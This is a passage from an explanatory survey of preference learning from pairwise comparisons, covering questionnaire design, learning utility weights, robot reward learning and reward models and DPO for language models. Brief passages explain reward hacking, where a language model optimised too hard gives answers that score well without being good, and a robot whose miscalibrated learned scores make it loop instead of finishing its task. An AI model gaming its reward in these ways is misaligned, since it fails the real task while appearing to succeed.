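| Questions chosen by | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance | 74.2% | 61.4% | 43.8% |
| Accuracy of all priorities | 77.5% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
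| Harker's original rule | 77.7% | 61.9% | 49.6% |
| Harker's rule, log version | 82.4% | 70.7% | 53.4% |
| ALEC | 82.1% | 68.2% | 56.0% |
| All 105 judgements | 85.5% | 76.1% | 67.5% |

A design meant to estimate all the priorities equally well did little better than chance at finding the winner, although it did well at ranking the whole list. Many of its questions concern options that have no prospect of coming first. Updating the ranking after each answer also raised ALEC's success rate by 4.2 percentage points compared with keeping the initial order, with 15 options and eight additional questions, but it made almost no difference with seven options.

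Patrick Harker's 1987 rule selects the pair whose answer would change the priorities most. The original version depends on whether a judgement is written as "A over B" or "B over A", but using logarithms removes this problem. The log version slightly outperformed ALEC at some budgets when noise was low or medium. On a published set of judgements about 11 workplace safety indicators, it found the top indicator in 97.2 percent of runs, compared with 92.6 percent for ALEC. When both methods used the same stopping rule, ALEC found the best option 0.1 to 5 percentage points more often but used slightly more questions.

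In simulations with 11 and 15 options, the stopping rule saved 11 to 36 percent of the additional questions allowed, or 8 to 24 percent of all questions once the initial judgements, which were always necessary, are counted. Between 28 and 70 percent of runs met the 10 percent limit, and the rest ran out of questions first. Among the runs that met it, at most 9.5 percent had a loss above 5 percent, which is just under the nominal 10 percent, although the margin of error extends to 13.5 percent.

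The result also depends on an initial assumption about how noisy the judgements are. A more optimistic assumption made ALEC stop earlier, but at the highest noise level, 17 to 18 percent of the runs that met the limit exceeded the permitted loss. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek have not yet tested the method with people, who may tire or let one judgement influence the next.

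## Predicting a person's answers and recovering their weights

A questionnaire that stops once the best option is clear usually leaves the weights uncertain. An adviser who expects new options may also want to predict how the person would compare any two options, or to know the weights themselves. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies both goals for a linear utility function whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The difficulty of each goal depends on who picks the questions and on how the person makes mistakes.

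### Two measures of error

The prediction error is the chance that the estimated weights give the wrong preference on a new pair from the same source as the earlier ones. "Wrong" means different from the person's true preference, not from the answer they happen to give, which may be a slip. The estimation error is the distance between the estimated weights ŵ and the true weights w,

√((ŵ₁ − w₁)² + … + (ŵₘ − wₘ)²).

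With two criteria, every pair that involves a trade-off has a break-even weight. A tenant's choice between flats that score (8, 3) and (4, 6) for size and quiet shows whether their weight on size is above or below 3/7. If the true weight is 0.62 and the estimate is 0.67, the estimate mispredicts exactly the pairs whose break-even weight lies between the two. That is 5 percent of pairs if the break-even weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and none if they are all below 0.5.

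### Questions the learner does not choose

Analysts often have to work with comparisons that someone else selected, which computer scientists call passive learning. If the answers contain no errors, such data are enough for good predictions. Weights that mispredict 5 percent of pairs have only a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, chance of fitting the answers to 100 random pairs. There are infinitely many possible weights, but a standard result on linear classifiers covers them all at once. To get the prediction error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order of

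(m + log(1/δ))/ε

comparisons, where m is the number of criteria. For six criteria, with ε and δ both at 5 percent, this is 180 times a constant.

There is no such guarantee for the weights. Ge and colleagues prove this with a source of pairs in which one option is always better on every criterion. If one flat is always both larger and quieter, a tenant with weights (0.9, 0.1) and a tenant with weights (0.1, 0.9) give identical answers, so even a million comparisons provide no information about the weights. The two tenants' weights are 1.13 apart, so any estimate must be off by at least half that distance, about 0.57, for one of them. The proof uses the extreme weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which this minimum error is about 0.71. Guessing at random doesn't help, since for one of the two the error will be that large at least half the time.

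Predictions for this source are perfect, whatever weights the learner picks. That is no longer true when the tenants choose between (8, 3) and (4, 6). The first tenant values these flats at 7.5 and 4.2 and chooses (8, 3), while the second values them at 3.5 and 5.8 and chooses (4, 6). A learner that has predicted every answer from the original source correctly still can't tell which tenant it is learning from. Good predictions on one source of pairs are therefore no evidence about trade-offs that the source never includes.

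### Pairs that are nearly tied

Prediction can also be hard. An option that is better by 0.001 units of utility wins 50.025 percent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. Identifying the better option with 95 percent confidence takes about 24 million answers, by the cautious inequality used earlier for two options. If a source produces only pairs like this, the learner can't predict the true preferences with any realistic amount of data.

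Ge and colleagues show that this problem affects every noise model in which the chance of a mistake rises smoothly to one half as two options approach a tie, including Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry. Their stated bound on the number of comparisons grows exponentially with 1/ε, but their argument rules out any fixed number, because the pairs can be arbitrarily close to a tie.

This is partly because of how they measure error. Mispredicting a near tie counts as much as mispredicting an obvious preference, although acting on the wrong prediction would leave the person only 0.001 units worse off. And if the task were to predict the person's next answer, including any slips, even someone who knew the true weights would be right only 50.025 percent of the time, so learning the weights would barely improve the predictions.

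Two conditions together make prediction efficient again. The options must be well spread out, without too many of them in any thin slice of the space of possible scores, and with few extreme values. The noise must also fade quickly enough as options move apart. Together these ensure the Tsybakov condition, which limits the share of pairs on which the person is almost guessing. For every t up to one half, the share of pairs with an error chance of at least 1/2 − t must be no more than

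A × t^(α/(1−α)),

for some constants A and α. Suppose utility differences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the answers follow Bradley–Terry. A tenth of the pairs then differ by less than 0.1, and on these the person is wrong more than 47.5 percent of the time. Halving the limit on the difference halves the share of such pairs, which satisfies the condition with α = 1/2. The number of comparisons then grows as a power of 1/ε, though the power may be large.

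### What mistakes reveal about weights

Noise can make the weights easier to learn. Take a pair in which flat A is better than flat B by 2 units of size and 0.5 units of quiet. Someone who never errs always picks A, which says nothing about the weights. Under Bradley–Terry, a tenant sometimes picks B by mistake, and does so more often when A's advantage is small. With a weight of w on size, that advantage is

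2w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 1.5w.

If the tenant picks A 73 percent of the time, the logistic curve gives a utility difference of 1.0, so w is 0.33. If the noise in the difference is instead standard normal, the same 73 percent gives a difference of about 0.61, and w is only 0.08. If the tenant picks the less preferred flat by mistake on 27 percent of all questions, however different the flats are, the answers again contain no information about w.

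The gap between 0.33 and 0.08 arises because the calculation fixes both the scale of the weights, by making them add up to 1, and the amount of noise. An analyst who doesn't know how noisy the tenant's answers are can let the answers determine the overall scale of the weights, but this requires a second pair. Suppose that in this pair A is better by 0.5 units of size and 2 units of quiet, and the tenant picks it 82 percent of the time. The logistic model then gives weights of 0.33 and 0.67, and the normal model gives 0.21 and 0.40. Size has 33 percent of the total weight in the logistic model and 34 percent in the normal model. The choice between these two models hardly affects the relative weights, although a very different kind of noise would.

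Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can reveal distances between sequences of actions too. But they stress that this relies on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

Without any assumption about the noise, even the order of the options' average utilities is uncertain. If random influences usually give A a slight boost but occasionally give B a huge one, a person could pick A 70 percent of the time although B has the higher average utility. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can replace assumptions about the noise. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so their response times also indicate how far apart the options are in utility.

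### Why the pairs have to vary

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a guarantee for weights learned from noisy answers. They use maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. (Developers of language models fit reward models, which score a model's answers, in the same way.) If the answers follow Bradley–Terry, then with probability at least 1 − δ the typical error in the estimated utility differences is at most

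C × √((m + log(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of comparisons and C depends on how large utilities can be. "Typical error" here means the root of the average squared error over the observed pairs. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

This guarantee covers utility differences between options like those already compared. It extends to the weights only if the pairs vary enough. If every flat that is one unit larger is also one unit quieter, the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights, so an analyst can't estimate each weight separately. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the score differences must stay above some positive number. This eigenvalue measures how much the pairs vary in the direction where they vary least.

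If half the pairs differ only by one unit of size and the other half only by one unit of quiet, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5. If instead half the pairs differ by (1, 1) and half by (1, 0.9), it is about 0.0013, and the guarantee requires about 380 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Both sets identify the weights in principle, but the second does so only through the small difference between 1 and 0.9.

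Too little noise is also a problem. A person chooses the better option 99.3 percent of the time when its utility is higher by 5, and 99.9 percent of the time when it is higher by 7, so distinguishing the two differences takes many answers. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, raising the largest utility an option can have from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons by almost 900. With no noise, the guarantee no longer holds, and the example of the larger and quieter flats applies again.

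Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use the same ideas to explain prediction. A prediction is correct whenever the error in the estimated utility difference is smaller than the true difference. Accuracy therefore depends on how far apart the options are and on connectivity, their measure of how well the observed pairs cover the differences that matter for new pairs. For linear utilities, connectivity is again a smallest eigenvalue. In their simulations with 16 items, connectivity and accuracy were both low when the losing options were mostly very weak or mostly very strong. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy.

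They also tested what happens when Bradley–Terry is the wrong model. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was right and 6.6 points when it was wrong. The fitted scores approached the same values in both cases. More data brings the estimates closer to the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, but that model's probabilities may still be some way from the person's real choice probabilities.

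### Binary search for weights

A learner who can choose the questions can make sure the pairs vary. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose score difference the earlier data cover worst. After many pairs like (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), this would be a pair that trades size against quiet.

When answers are free of error, Ge and colleagues use binary search. Each question has a break-even weight in the middle of the remaining range, so each answer halves the range. The table shows this for a tenant with a true weight of 0.62 on size. Each question offers a choice between one extra unit of size and some amount of extra quiet.

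| Query | Extra quiet offered | Tenant prefers | Weight on size is between |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Size | 0.500 and 1.000 |
| 2 | 3.00 | Quiet | 0.500 and 0.750 |
| 3 | 1.67 | Quiet | 0.500 and 0.625 |
| 4 | 1.29 | Size | 0.563 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 1.46 | Size | 0.594 and 0.625 |
| 6 | 1.56 | Size | 0.609 and 0.625 |

The middle of the final range is 0.617. Six answers locate the weight to within 0.008, whatever its true value. If the pairs are instead chosen at random, with break-even weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, narrowing the range this much takes about 127 comparisons on average. To halve the range again, the active learner asks one more question, while the passive learner has to double its total number of comparisons.

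With m criteria there are m − 1 weights to find, since the last follows from the total. The algorithm searches in m − 1 perpendicular directions, one after the other, until the remaining weights fit in a cube with sides of 2ε/√(m − 1). The centre of such a cube is at most ε from any point in it. The number of queries is on the order of

m log(√m/ε).

For six criteria and an error of 0.05, the sides are 0.045 long. Five halvings in each of five directions are enough, which takes 25 queries. The method also works when the source of pairs makes passive learning impossible, because the learner no longer uses that source.

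### Repeating questions when answers vary

Binary search leads to the questions people answer least reliably. In the sixth query above, the two choices differ by only 0.027 units of utility. Under Bradley–Terry, the tenant would answer correctly only 50.7 percent of the time, and a wrong answer would permanently exclude the true weight.

Ge and colleagues therefore ask each question many times and follow the majority. If the vote is too close, the algorithm stops searching in that direction, because a close vote suggests that the true weights are already near the break-even point. The number of repetitions is proportional to

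1/(p₀ − 1/2)²,

where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer when the utility difference is ε/√(m − 1). For two criteria, an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires about three million repetitions of each question. This assumes a very erratic person, who would pick the best possible option over the worst only 73 percent of the time. With a tenth of the noise, the formula still requires about 30,000.

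Ge and colleagues conclude that their method needs far fewer answers than passive learning even under noise, but their formula doesn't support this. Close to a tie, p₀ − 1/2 is about a quarter of the utility difference, so the number of repetitions grows with 1/ε², as in Zhu and colleagues' bound. Choosing the questions still avoids a poor selection of pairs, but it no longer brings the rapid gains of binary search.

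If the noise is logistic and the analyst knows how large it is, repeating one well-chosen question can take far fewer answers than a series of majority votes. For example, the analyst could repeatedly ask the less noisy tenant to choose between one unit of size and one unit of quiet. With a weight of 0.62 on size, this tenant picks size about 92 percent of the time, and the analyst can calculate the weight from that rate. About 50 answers give the weight to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and about 1,300 give it to within 0.01. The majority vote makes weaker assumptions, since it uses the shape of the curve only to decide how many times to ask each question.

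Both calculations treat repeated answers as independent. But a person who hears the same question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it, even if it was wrong. Asking similar questions with different scores would reduce this problem. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* compared the binary search algorithm with several other methods in simulations, and binary search lost the most accuracy when answers were noisy.

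### Can options be made to order?

Binary search requires pairs with exact score differences. An analyst can write such pairs if the options are descriptions on paper. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* gives a formula for the score differences that produce any desired cut through the remaining weights. Only the differences matter, so the analyst can add the same amount to both options' scores on any attribute. Comparing products with scores of (5, 3, 4) and (4, 4, 4) is equivalent to comparing products with scores of (7.3, 4.8, 6.1) and (6.3, 5.8, 6.1). The first pair is easier to compare, while the second may look more like real products.

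Multiplying all the differences by the same number doesn't move the break-even point either, and it makes the answers more reliable if the noise stays the same. In the sixth query, comparing ten units of size against 15.6 units of quiet would raise the share of correct answers from 50.7 to 57 percent. But the flats soon become unrealistic, and people may be less consistent when they compare options they can't imagine.

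Options are much harder to construct when the scores come from a computer program, such as a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The analyst then has to find a text that produces the required numbers. Ge and colleagues count only the queries and assume that someone can find a suitable option to any desired precision. They note that researchers have generated useful artificial examples for text classification, but that the problem remains a challenge for language models. Even a text that produces the right numbers may not make sense to the person judging it.

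Restricting the questions to existing options avoids this, but limits what can be learned from the answers. The six pairs formed by the cheese, duck, fish and ham sandwiches have break-even weights on flavour between 0.5 and 0.75, so no comparison between them can distinguish a customer with a weight of 0.1 from one with a weight of 0.4. Asking both customers to compare the cheese sandwich with an invented egg sandwich, which scores 2 for flavour and 10 for price, would distinguish them, because only the first prefers the egg.

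## Teaching a robot which behaviour a person prefers

A simulator can produce almost any movement a robot is capable of, so roboticists can create the specific options they want compared more easily than most analysts can. A person watches two trajectories (sequences of positions and actions), such as two ways of carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop, and picks the better one. A program uses these choices to learn a reward function, the roboticists' term for a utility function over trajectories. The function is often linear, with weights on features such as speed or distance from the laptop.

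The robot then follows the trajectory with the highest reward. Its owner never sees the weights, so an error in them matters only if it changes what the robot does. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that programs should therefore choose questions that help identify the behaviour the person prefers, even if the exact weights remain uncertain.

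### Learning as much as possible about the weights

The method they criticise keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. It picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. If H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits, this equals

H(answer) − average of H(answer if the weights were known).

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, explain the two parts of the gain. The first is large when the program can't predict the answer, and the second is small when the person would be sure of it. If two trajectories are almost identical, the program can't predict the answer, but the person would be guessing too, so both parts are 1 bit and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

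In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), people answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by an older method, volume removal. In both tasks where participants compared the resulting trajectories, they preferred those learned through information gain.

Choosing questions by information gain can still waste some of them. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door in 4 minutes across a lawn, 5 by road, or 7 by a detour. The owner would accept up to g extra minutes to keep the robot off the grass, so the lawn route counts as 4 + g minutes. The program assigns equal probability to g being 0.5, 2, 4 or 8. The lawn is best if g is 0.5, the road is best otherwise, and the detour is never best.

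If the owner makes no mistakes, asking "lawn or detour?" separates 0.5 and 2 from 4 and 8, which gives 1 bit of information. Asking "lawn or road?" separates 0.5 from the rest, which gives only 0.81 bits. A program that maximises information gain therefore asks about the detour. Half the time the owner will pick the lawn, which leaves the best route uncertain, whereas the question about the road would always have settled it. Even after establishing that g is at least 2, the program can gain information by asking whether g is 2, 4 or 8, although the robot will take the road in any case.

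The robot can learn g here, unlike the weights that no answer from a given source can reveal, but doing so doesn't improve its behaviour.

### Asking about the costliest mistake

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, had already proposed choosing questions by their effect on behaviour. Their program shows only trajectories that are optimal for some plausible weights, so it would never show the detour. They define regret as the cost of the chosen trajectory divided by the lowest possible cost. If g is 8 and the robot crosses the lawn, the cost is 12 instead of 5, so the regret is 2.4. If g is 0.5 and the robot takes the road, the cost is 5 instead of 4.5, so the regret is about 1.1.

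For each pair of plausible sets of weights, the program adds the regret in both directions and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two sets. It then shows the trajectories for the highest-scoring pair, here the lawn and the road. This resembles the minimax-regret question about ham and duck, but the program works with probabilities, so later answers can correct a mistake.

Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in simulations of ten questions each. For a self-driving car with four features, information gain produced more accurate weights, but the resulting trajectories were equally good. With more features, maximum regret led to better trajectories. The difference was largest for a mobile robot with 19 weights, 18 of them for areas that a user wanted it to use or avoid. Both methods estimated these weights poorly, but maximum regret found the best path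 in nearly every run after five questions. After eight questions, the paths from information gain were still about 15 percent worse than the best path on average.

The questions were also easier to answer. In the four-feature test, simulated users had a 94 percent chance of answering correctly, compared with 84 percent under information gain, because trajectories with high regret differ clearly in cost.

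A robot that has learned a good trajectory for one situation may not perform well in another. For the four-feature car, excess cost in new traffic situations correlated strongly with excess cost in the training situation (0.92) but only weakly with error in the weights (0.28). For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted performance between new start and end points. A robot that has learned which corridors to avoid on one side of a building may have learned nothing about the other side. Perfect weights would work in every situation, but a robot rarely learns them from ten questions.

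Maximum regret also requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, and this planning is often slow or unreliable. The method is designed to find the best trajectory, so it may not help someone who wants to compare any two trajectories.

### Making plausible reward functions agree

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide what matters. The designer supplies a measure f(w, w′) of how alike two reward functions are, where w and w′ are their weights. Ideally the program would compare its estimate with the true reward function, but it doesn't know the true one. Instead it draws two sets of weights at random from its current beliefs and treats one as a stand-in for the truth. It then picks the question expected to make such pairs most alike, by maximising

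the sum, over possible answers, of E[P(answer given w) × P(answer given w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer given w)],

where E is the average over random draws. A pair counts for more if both reward functions make the answer likely. The sum is therefore the average likeness after each answer, weighted by the chance of that answer. The program can use the same draws to score every candidate question, so it doesn't have to recalculate its beliefs for each one.

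In the lawn example, f is 1 if two values of g lead to the same best route and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two random draws of g lead to the same best route 62.5 percent of the time. Asking about the detour raises this to an expected 75 percent, and asking about the road raises it to 100 percent. The program asks about the road, then stops, because no further question can improve the score.

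Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the probability of w after the new answer. This f doesn't depend on w′, so the average over w′ cancels the denominator. This leaves the expected log-probability of the weights, which is their negative entropy, so maximising it minimises the remaining uncertainty. In the example, the detour question leaves two equally likely values, for a score of log₂(1/2) = −1. The road question leaves one value a quarter of the time and three values otherwise, for an average of −1.19, so the detour question again scores higher. The algebra is sound, but information gain fits the idea behind the formula less well, because this f doesn't compare two reward functions.

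Ellis and colleagues tested three measures of likeness:

- Log-likelihood measures how much probability each reward function gives to the answers the other would favour.
- The ρ-projection turns each reward function into choice probabilities over a fixed set of trajectories, using Luce's rule, and measures the distance between the two lists.
- EPIC, a distance from earlier work, disregards differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged, such as "shaping" rewards that guide a robot along the way.

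Ellis and colleagues describe the ρ-projection as a comparison of rankings, but it also depends on the size of the gaps between utilities. Ana's utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for three holidays become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while Ben's utilities of 100, 2 and 1 become almost exactly 1, 0 and 0. The measure puts Ana and Ben far apart even though they rank the holidays identically. Someone who used it to learn only the order would therefore still be asking questions about the size of the gaps.

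### Three tests with simulated answers

In each test, the program asked questions in one domain and the researchers judged the learned reward function in another. They simulated every answer with a noisy choice model, tuned so that about 95 percent of answers agreed with the true reward.

The first test used artificial trajectories with 15 features. All of them were normally distributed in the original domain, but in the new domain ten were always close to either −1 or 1. Over 50 random sets of true weights, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions both beat information gain on both measures, and each did best on its own measure.

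In the second test, a robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The reward was the negative distance from the spoon to an unknown target position. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward function was for a Jaco arm. All three new versions beat information gain on all three measures.

The third test used Reddit comments. The program learned from answers about which of two comments on a veterinary forum was better written, and was then tested on comments from a philosophy forum. The features included readability, sentiment and relevance to the original post. The comments were real, but the preferences were simulated using 50 random sets of weights. The log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions again beat information gain. This time, the log-likelihood version eventually beat the ρ-projection version even on the ρ-projection measure, though not within the first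 few questions. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the program chose one question at a time without planning ahead, or because some measures suit some domains better.

Choosing questions by the measure one cares about is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee the best result. The paper reports that the largest improvement over information gain was 85 percent but doesn't link this figure to a particular test or measure, so readers can't convert it into a number of questions saved.

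The tests also don't separate two possible sources of improvement. The new versions ignore irrelevant differences in the weights and, unlike information gain, could use examples from the domain where the reward function would be applied. With the feeding robot, different target positions call for different behaviour, so most of the improvement there probably came from knowing about the second arm. A test without a change of domain would have shown more clearly how much came from ignoring irrelevant differences.

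### Newer ways to choose questions

Much of the work since then has kept information gain and changed other parts of the method. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that each person has an ideal point, like the curry eater's ideal heat, and prefers options closer to it, but answers less reliably when both options are far from it. In their model, with the noise setting at 0.1, a person picks the closer option 99 percent of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 2, but only 65 percent of the time if they are 11 and 12.

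Their program calculates a good question directly instead of scoring thousands of candidates. It places two options on opposite sides of the current estimate of the person's ideal point, in the direction where that estimate is least certain, and neither too close together nor too far apart. The researchers used it to tune the controller of a simulated robot, which then followed its path more accurately than with the other methods tested. If the designer can build any option, the ideal point is the best option, so learning the parameters and finding the best behaviour are the same task.

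*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines information gain with an idea from Wilde and colleagues. The program draws several plausible sets of weights, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the most informative pair. It also changes the simulated surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel, to present trade-offs absent from the original map. In a study with 25 people and six questions per task, the median correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.97 for carrying objects over a table and 0.78 for street navigation. The better of two rival methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the table task was not statistically significant.

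People often begin by demonstrating a task, and they attend more to some features than others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone who guides a knife-carrying robot safely around a stove but forgets to keep it away from people. Their program keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then uses information gain to choose its questions, so it asks mostly about the neglected features. In simulations, this improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13 percent on average after five questions, and by 30.8 percent in the best case.

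The program can also tell people which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 participants, this made the questions easier and the learned rewards more accurate, though one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit peaked early and then declined, because people who judge only the distance to a bystander don't reveal how much it matters compared with the distance to a laptop.

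In both studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should do. This tests whether people can communicate an assigned preference, but not whether the program can identify what they themselves prefer.

Choosing questions by information gain can take more questions than another method, even when the goal is to predict preferences. In simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a rule called boundary lookahead needed 413 questions to reach a 10 percent error rate, compared with 563 for information gain and 958 for random selection.

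Ellis and colleagues left open how to handle reward functions with very many parameters, such as neural networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes training the network briefly, finding the few directions in which its parameters moved most, and tracking uncertainty only along those. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) applies the idea of behavioural likeness to evaluation, scoring a reward function from −1 to 1 by how well its ranking of trajectories matches a person's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a smooth version of this score as a training objective.

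### Reward or advantage?

All these methods for choosing questions assume that people prefer the trajectory with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people often judge how good each decision was. The advantage of an action is

(total reward from taking the action and then acting optimally) − (total reward from acting optimally throughout).

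It is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so a model based on reward predicts that people choose each clip half the time. But each step away wastes two steps, one to go and one to return, so the advantages add up to 0 for the first clip and −4 for the second. If people follow a Bradley–Terry model based on advantage, they choose the first clip 98 percent of the time. Knox and colleagues had earlier found that advantage explained people's actual answers better than reward did.

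A program that assumes answers reflect reward will then learn advantages and treat them as rewards. This does no harm if it learns them exactly. A step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, so the robot still heads for the goal. It may even learn faster than with the true rewards, because each score already shows whether the step was good.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal whether every step's score is too high by the same amount. If the program adds 1.5 to each, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 instead of 0, and a step away scores −0.5 instead of −2. The robot can then gain a point each time it steps away and back, so it never arrives. If the scores are too low, a robot that should keep working may look for the quickest way to finish. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations that compared treating the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring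 action at each step. Performance differed in 75 of them, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best round trip's total score correctly predicted which approach did better. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, reduces the problem.

A program that mistakes advantage for reward could also go wrong when its surroundings change. If a bridge is closed, the program may learn a low score for heading towards it. That score is wrong once the bridge reopens, although the reward of losing 1 point per step is still right. Ellis and colleagues' simulated users answered according to reward, so their tests of moving to a new domain don't cover this risk.

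Judging by advantage also demands more of people, because they have to understand the environment well enough to know what the best action would have been, as *SP3O* (2026) points out. That paper proposes a model between the two, with weaker assumptions about what people know.

Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants a delivery game with known rewards. In one experiment, showing people each clip's total reward or its total shortfall from optimal play made their choices more consistent with the number shown, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to judge by either number had the same effect in that game. The training in total reward carried over to a new game, but the training in shortfall did not, possibly because the shortfall training was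 more tiring.

Training people to judge by total reward brought their answers closer to a model that assumes they judge that way, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. Changing only the wording of the question also influenced people's answers, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

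## Training language models on comparisons

Developers of language models also learn reward functions from comparisons. Someone reads two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is best, and a neural network called a reward model learns from these judgments to score each answer. Some uses of these scores depend only on their order, while in others the size of the gaps between scores also affects how the language model behaves.

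### From rankings to scores

An early example is InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from them by minimising the average of

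−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. If the better answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the other, and the push is stronger when the reward model has the pair in the wrong order.

When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data because pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Training on all the pairs from one ranking in the same step solved the problem. The finished reward models predicted 72 percent of the preferences of labellers they had learned from and 70 percent of other labellers' preferences. Labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

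As with any Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the predicted preferences. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. So if a poem scores 3 and tax advice given for another prompt scores 2, we can't conclude that the poem is the better answer.

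The data are also sparse, because each answer in a typical reward-modelling dataset appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a leaderboard on which 130 language models had taken part in 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model can score an answer only by relying on what it has learned from answers with similar features.

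### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves this choice the same.

Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and π(y) the new one, training maximises

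average score − γ × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where both averages are over the new model's answers and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/γ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The scores now enter through an exponential, so their size matters.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent. The table compares best-of-four with reinforcement learning at γ = 1, for three sets of scores that all rank A first and C last.

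| Answer | Original model | Best-of-four, any of these scores | Trained on 2, 1, 0 | Trained on 4, 1, 0 | Trained on 2, 1.9, 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10% | 34% | 34% | 79% | 22% |
| B | 30% | 53% | 38% | 12% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 13% | 28% | 9% | 18% |

Best-of-four returns A whenever at least one of the four draws is A. This happens 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent of the time, regardless of the gaps between the scores. The trained model's most common answer is A with one set of scores and B with the other two. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving γ, so a developer can correct for the overall scale by adjusting γ. But no value of γ makes the scores 2, 1, 0 produce the same model as 2, 1.9, 0.

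Without the penalty, the ideal solution would always give answer A, and only the order would matter again. Developers keep the penalty partly because reward models are imperfect. A language model trained too hard to maximize the score may give answers that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking.

Many developers now use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula so that γ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the score of answer y, and fits these scores to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The data contain only ordered pairs, but the gaps between the fitted scores still determine how far the model moves. *Jais 2* (2026) lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models trained with DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used DPO for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, then another method to align the model with a written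 charter.

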